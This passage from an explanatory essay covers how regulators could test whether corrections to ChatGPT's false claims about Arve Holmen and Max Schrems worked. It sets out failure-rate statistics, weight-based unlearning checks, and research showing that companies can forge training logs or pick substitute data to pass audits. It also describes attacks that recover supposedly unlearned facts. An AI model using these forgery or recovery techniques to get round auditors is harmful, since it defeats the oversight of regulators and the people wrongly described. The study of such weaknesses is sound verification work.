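If a system gives a false answer with probability $p$, the chance of getting $n$ independent answers without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95 percent confidence:

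$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

With 300 clean answers, $p$ is just under 1 percent. If users ask about Holmen 1,000 times a year, that rate still allows about ten false answers a year. The true number could be zero, but the test can't show that.

To support a rate of 1 in 10,000, the tester needs

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 29{,}956$$

clean answers. At 1,000 questions a year, that rate would mean about one false answer in ten years. For an accusation of murdering one's children, this seems a more reasonable target than 1 percent.

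A test can still be useful after a single failure. Scholten and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard formula that also covers tests with failures. One failure in 300 answers supports a failure rate below about 1.6 percent. To support a rate below 1 percent with one failure, the tester needs 473 answers.

The tester has to set the number of answers in advance and report every test. If the true failure rate is 1 percent, a test of 300 answers will find no failures about 5 percent of the time. A company that ran 20 such tests would have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one with no failures, which it could show the regulator.

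Simple pass-or-fail marking is also more efficient than grading how bad each answer is. For graded scores, Scholten and colleagues give a bound that adds

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2n}}$$

to the observed share of answers above a chosen score. With 300 answers, $\epsilon$ is 7 percentage points even if no answer exceeds that score. Reducing it to 1 point takes about 15,000 answers.

Nobody will read 30,000 answers, so a second model would probably have to mark them. If that model misses one false accusation in five, 300 clean verdicts support an upper limit of about 1.25 percent on the failure rate, instead of 1 percent. The tester can estimate its miss rate by giving it answers with false accusations deliberately written into them. The model will also wrongly flag some answers, such as accurate summaries of Holmen's complaint, so a person should check the answers it flags.

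All these figures apply only to the kinds of question in the sample. Suppose 5 percent of real questions about Holmen are in Norwegian, and ChatGPT answers half of those with a false accusation. Users would then get about 25 false answers per 1,000 questions, but a test only in English could find none. Similarly, asking one question 300 times doesn't show how ChatGPT answers other questions.

The *Leak@k* results show how much questions can differ in their risk of revealing a fact. After NPO, an answer had, on average, a 20.6 percent chance of revealing the fact. If every question had carried that same risk, practically all of them would have produced at least one revealing answer in 128 attempts. About a quarter did not, so the risk must have been concentrated in some of the questions.

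A tester can reduce this problem by calculating a separate limit for each kind of question. Three languages, search on or off, and short or long conversations make 12 combinations, so at 300 answers each, the test needs 3,600 answers. But with 12 limits, there is a greater chance that at least one is wrong. To be 95 percent confident that all 12 are right, the tester needs 546 answers per combination, or 6,552 in total.

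Ideally, the tester would draw questions at random from those that users really ask. OpenAI has these in its logs, but an outside tester doesn't, and the logs will contain few questions about many of the people a chatbot misdescribes. Even a perfect sample of ordinary questions wouldn't cover someone who deliberately looks for a way around the correction. Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge this and point to statistical methods for cases where the questions change after the test, but those methods still need some assumption about how the questions will change. A random sample therefore can't confirm the CNIL's condition that nobody can circumvent a filter. A regulator could hire people to try to break the filter, but their failure would show only that they couldn't break it in the time they had.

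### Tests with access to the weights

Even 30,000 answers free of the false claim can't show that it has been removed from the model, because unlearned facts can return with a little further training. To rule out such a return, a tester needs the model's weights and, for comparison, a model that never learned the claim.

In the *Leak@k* study, a model trained without the facts still gave the correct answer at least once in 128 attempts for 62 percent of the questions, presumably by guessing. Another test set included a question about which bus route would replace route 666 to the Polish town of Hel. The answer, 669, came from a news article, but a model trained without the article also produced it within 64 attempts.

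The target is therefore the clean model's score, not zero. RULE's model scored far below that target, which suggests that it was avoiding the right answers.

Two recent methods try to tell from a model's internal workings whether unlearning has removed something. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measure how much each weight matters to a model's predictions on a set of texts. For each weight $\theta_i$, they calculate

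$$F_i = \text{average of } \left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's prediction error on a text. They then measure how far unlearning has changed the whole list of these values, as a percentage of its original size. They do this separately for the texts to forget, texts on neighboring subjects and general texts.

One study compared 12 ways of unlearning hazardous knowledge in a single model, Llama 3.1 8B. One of them, RMU, changed the study's measure by 7.0 percent on the texts to forget, 6.0 percent on neighboring subjects and only 0.2 percent on general text. A test that used only general text for comparison would have missed the change on neighboring subjects.

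The researchers then retrained 11 of the 12 unlearned versions to see how much of the hazardous knowledge returned. Perhaps unexpectedly, versions with a larger internal change on the texts to forget tended to recover more accuracy (rank correlation 0.65). After RMU, retraining restored 27 percentage points of accuracy.

Six of the 11 versions explain part of this correlation. In three, unlearning had changed almost nothing, so there was nothing to recover. Three others were so badly damaged that they recovered little of anything. The remaining five, all versions of a single model, had forgotten something and still worked, and these are the ones a regulator would care about. Ataee and Triantafillou say that a large change is not a "certificate of durable removal", and recommend using TRIAGE alongside tests of the model's answers.

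TRIAGE would probably reveal little about a correction for one person. Most unlearning runs on TOFU's invented authors barely changed the measure. The researchers say this could mean either that the method removed a small set of facts with little disturbance or that it failed.

The second method, from November 2026, looks for knowledge that a model has but doesn't express. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, take a question about a subject and a copy with the name replaced. They run both through the model and subtract one internal vector from the other:

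$$\Delta v_i = h(q_i) - h(a_i),$$

where $q_i$ is the original question, $a_i$ is the anonymous version, and $h$ is the vector that the model computes at a chosen layer. (With several anonymous versions, they subtract the average.) Most of what comes from the wording cancels out. If the model knows the subject, the differences from many questions should point in similar directions. If it doesn't, they should scatter.

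This worked well for telling known subjects from unknown ones. In all ten models tested, the differences were more closely aligned for questions about Harry Potter than for questions about TOFU's invented authors, whom the models could not have learned about.

Predicting whether forgotten knowledge could be recovered was harder. The researchers applied five unlearning methods to three models and three subjects, then tried four kinds of attack. For three of the attacks, the best measures had correlations with success of about 0.5 or −0.5, depending on the attack. More scatter went with less recovery when the attacker put worked examples in the prompt, but with more recovery when the attacker optimized the prompt by computer or altered the model's internal activity. No measure reliably predicted the success of the fourth attack, which tries to detect whether a text was in the training data.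 A regulator therefore couldn't treat scatter as a general sign of safety.

A more basic problem in Holmen's case is that the method detects knowledge about a subject, not a particular false belief. A model that makes up the murder story may know nothing about him and so appear ignorant both before and after a correction, while one that has learned from newspapers that the story is false does know something about him.

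Peleg and colleagues use invented authors because they have no "true oracle", meaning a large model trained without the chosen subject. For Holmen, the tester could similarly ask the same questions about made-up Norwegians and count the answers that contain accusations of crimes. If the rate were 1 percent for them and 3 percent for Holmen, a test with about 770 answers in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were the same, the remaining accusations would reflect the model's general tendency to invent crimes rather than a belief about Holmen.

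There is no standard test yet for whether a correction has worked. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) concludes that the field still lacks a verification method that is both accurate and broadly applicable. It proposes examining a model's internal representations instead of relying mainly on its predictions.

### Whether a company can prove what it did

A company might offer its new weights and a training log as proof that it retrained without the disputed data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that neither can prove this.

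Their argument depends on the fact that different batches of training examples can have almost the same average gradient, which the program uses to adjust the weights at each step. Suppose a batch in OpenAI's log contains a page with the wrong birthday for Schrems. If another batch without that page would have changed the weights in nearly the same way, a dishonest company could write that batch into the log instead.

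An auditor can check a step by repeating it. If the weights were $w_t$ before the step and $w_{t+1}$ after it, the auditor accepts the substitute batch $\tilde{x}$ when

$$\|w_{t+1} - g(w_t, \tilde{x})\| \leq \varepsilon,$$

where $g$ is the training step. The auditor has to allow a small error $\varepsilon$ because computers don't all round numbers in the same way. If the company replaces every batch that contained the page, the log will show a model that never trained on it, although the weights are exactly the same as before.

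Larger batches make this easier because their averages vary less. For a batch of $b$ examples, the probability that its average differs from the overall mean by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $\sigma^2/(b\varepsilon^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ measures how much individual examples vary. Thudi and colleagues tested this on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, and with batches of 1,000 images the error was about one millionth.

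Training with or without a particular page can produce the same weights, so inspecting the weights can't show whether the page was used. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can claim only that it used a particular unlearning procedure, and that outsiders have to audit the procedure itself.

Checking the procedure isn't foolproof either. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, showed that a company can retrain without the deleted data, keep an accurate log and still preserve much of what the old model learned from that data, by choosing remaining examples that have a similar effect. The company would pass even an exact check of every step. It would also pass a test in which people plant marked examples in the training data, ask for their removal and check whether the new model still reacts to them.

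One reply is that good substitutes are rare. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) cites earlier work that found exact forgery unrealistic, and proves that the set of data that could serve as a substitute is small. Its size is at most $\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the auditor's tolerance, $d$ is the number of dimensions of the data, and $r$ is a smaller number that depends on the model and data. If $d-r$ is 20, making the tolerance ten times stricter reduces this limit by a factor of ten billion. A random example is therefore very unlikely to work. The result is less reassuring if a company searches for substitutes deliberately, because a small set can still contain some.

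A company could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data. But a proof that every training step was correct doesn't show that the company chose the examples fairly. *zkUnlearner* (2025) therefore adds defenses against two known ways of choosing substitute examples. Zhang and colleagues also mention trusted hardware, which can record a computation so that the company can't easily alter the record. Either approach would probably be expensive for a model the size of ChatGPT's.

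Alkhatib and colleagues instead conclude from the possibility of forgery that auditors should test outputs. This works well for Schrems. If OpenAI forged a log and kept the old weights, the model would still give the wrong birthday, and anyone could find out by asking. Forgery is a bigger problem for people who object to the use of their data, because the data may never appear in the model's outputs.

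An audit could still help Schrems and Holmen with simpler questions, such as whether OpenAI had installed the filter it described, whether the database contained the right birthday, and whether the company had reported the tests it failed along with the ones it passed.

### Who could run the tests, and when

Holmen or noyb could ask ChatGPT a few hundred questions from an ordinary account. Collecting 30,000 answers would require a program, and OpenAI's interface for programmers may not have the same search function and filters as the chatbot. OpenAI could easily run the full test itself, but it has an interest in the result. A data protection authority can demand access to a company's data and equipment, so it could have an independent laboratory run the test. The laboratory should keep its exact questions secret, or OpenAI could train the model to answer them.

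Tests on the weights and an audit of OpenAI's records would have to take place at OpenAI or with its cooperation. The CNIL says that when a person asks for a copy of their data and the developer confirms that a generative model has memorized it, the developer should share its findings, including examples of the model's answers. A complainant could check those findings, but examples chosen by the company can't establish a failure rate.

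OpenAI would have to repeat the output test whenever it changed the model, the standing instructions, the search function or the filters. Fine-tuning and compression count as changes to the model. Search results can change without any action by OpenAI, so it should also test at regular intervals. If the system stayed the same for a year, 12 clean monthly tests of 300 answers each would support a failure rate below about 0.08 percent. After a substantial change, the count would have to start again.

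These tests require the company to keep information about the people who complained. For Schrems, it could keep only the right birthday and count every other date as a failure. For Holmen, it could keep his name and the fact that he has never been accused of a crime, without storing the murder story. A relearning test, however, requires a copy of the old claim, because the tester has to train the model on it. The CNIL says that when people supply details to help a company find their data, the company may use those details only to handle their requests, so OpenAI would have to keep this information separate from its training text.

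Testing a correction can also produce more false claims. If ChatGPT accused Holmen of a crime in 1 percent of its answers, a test with 30,000 answers would produce about 300 new false accusations against him, and the tester would have to keep at least some of them as evidence.
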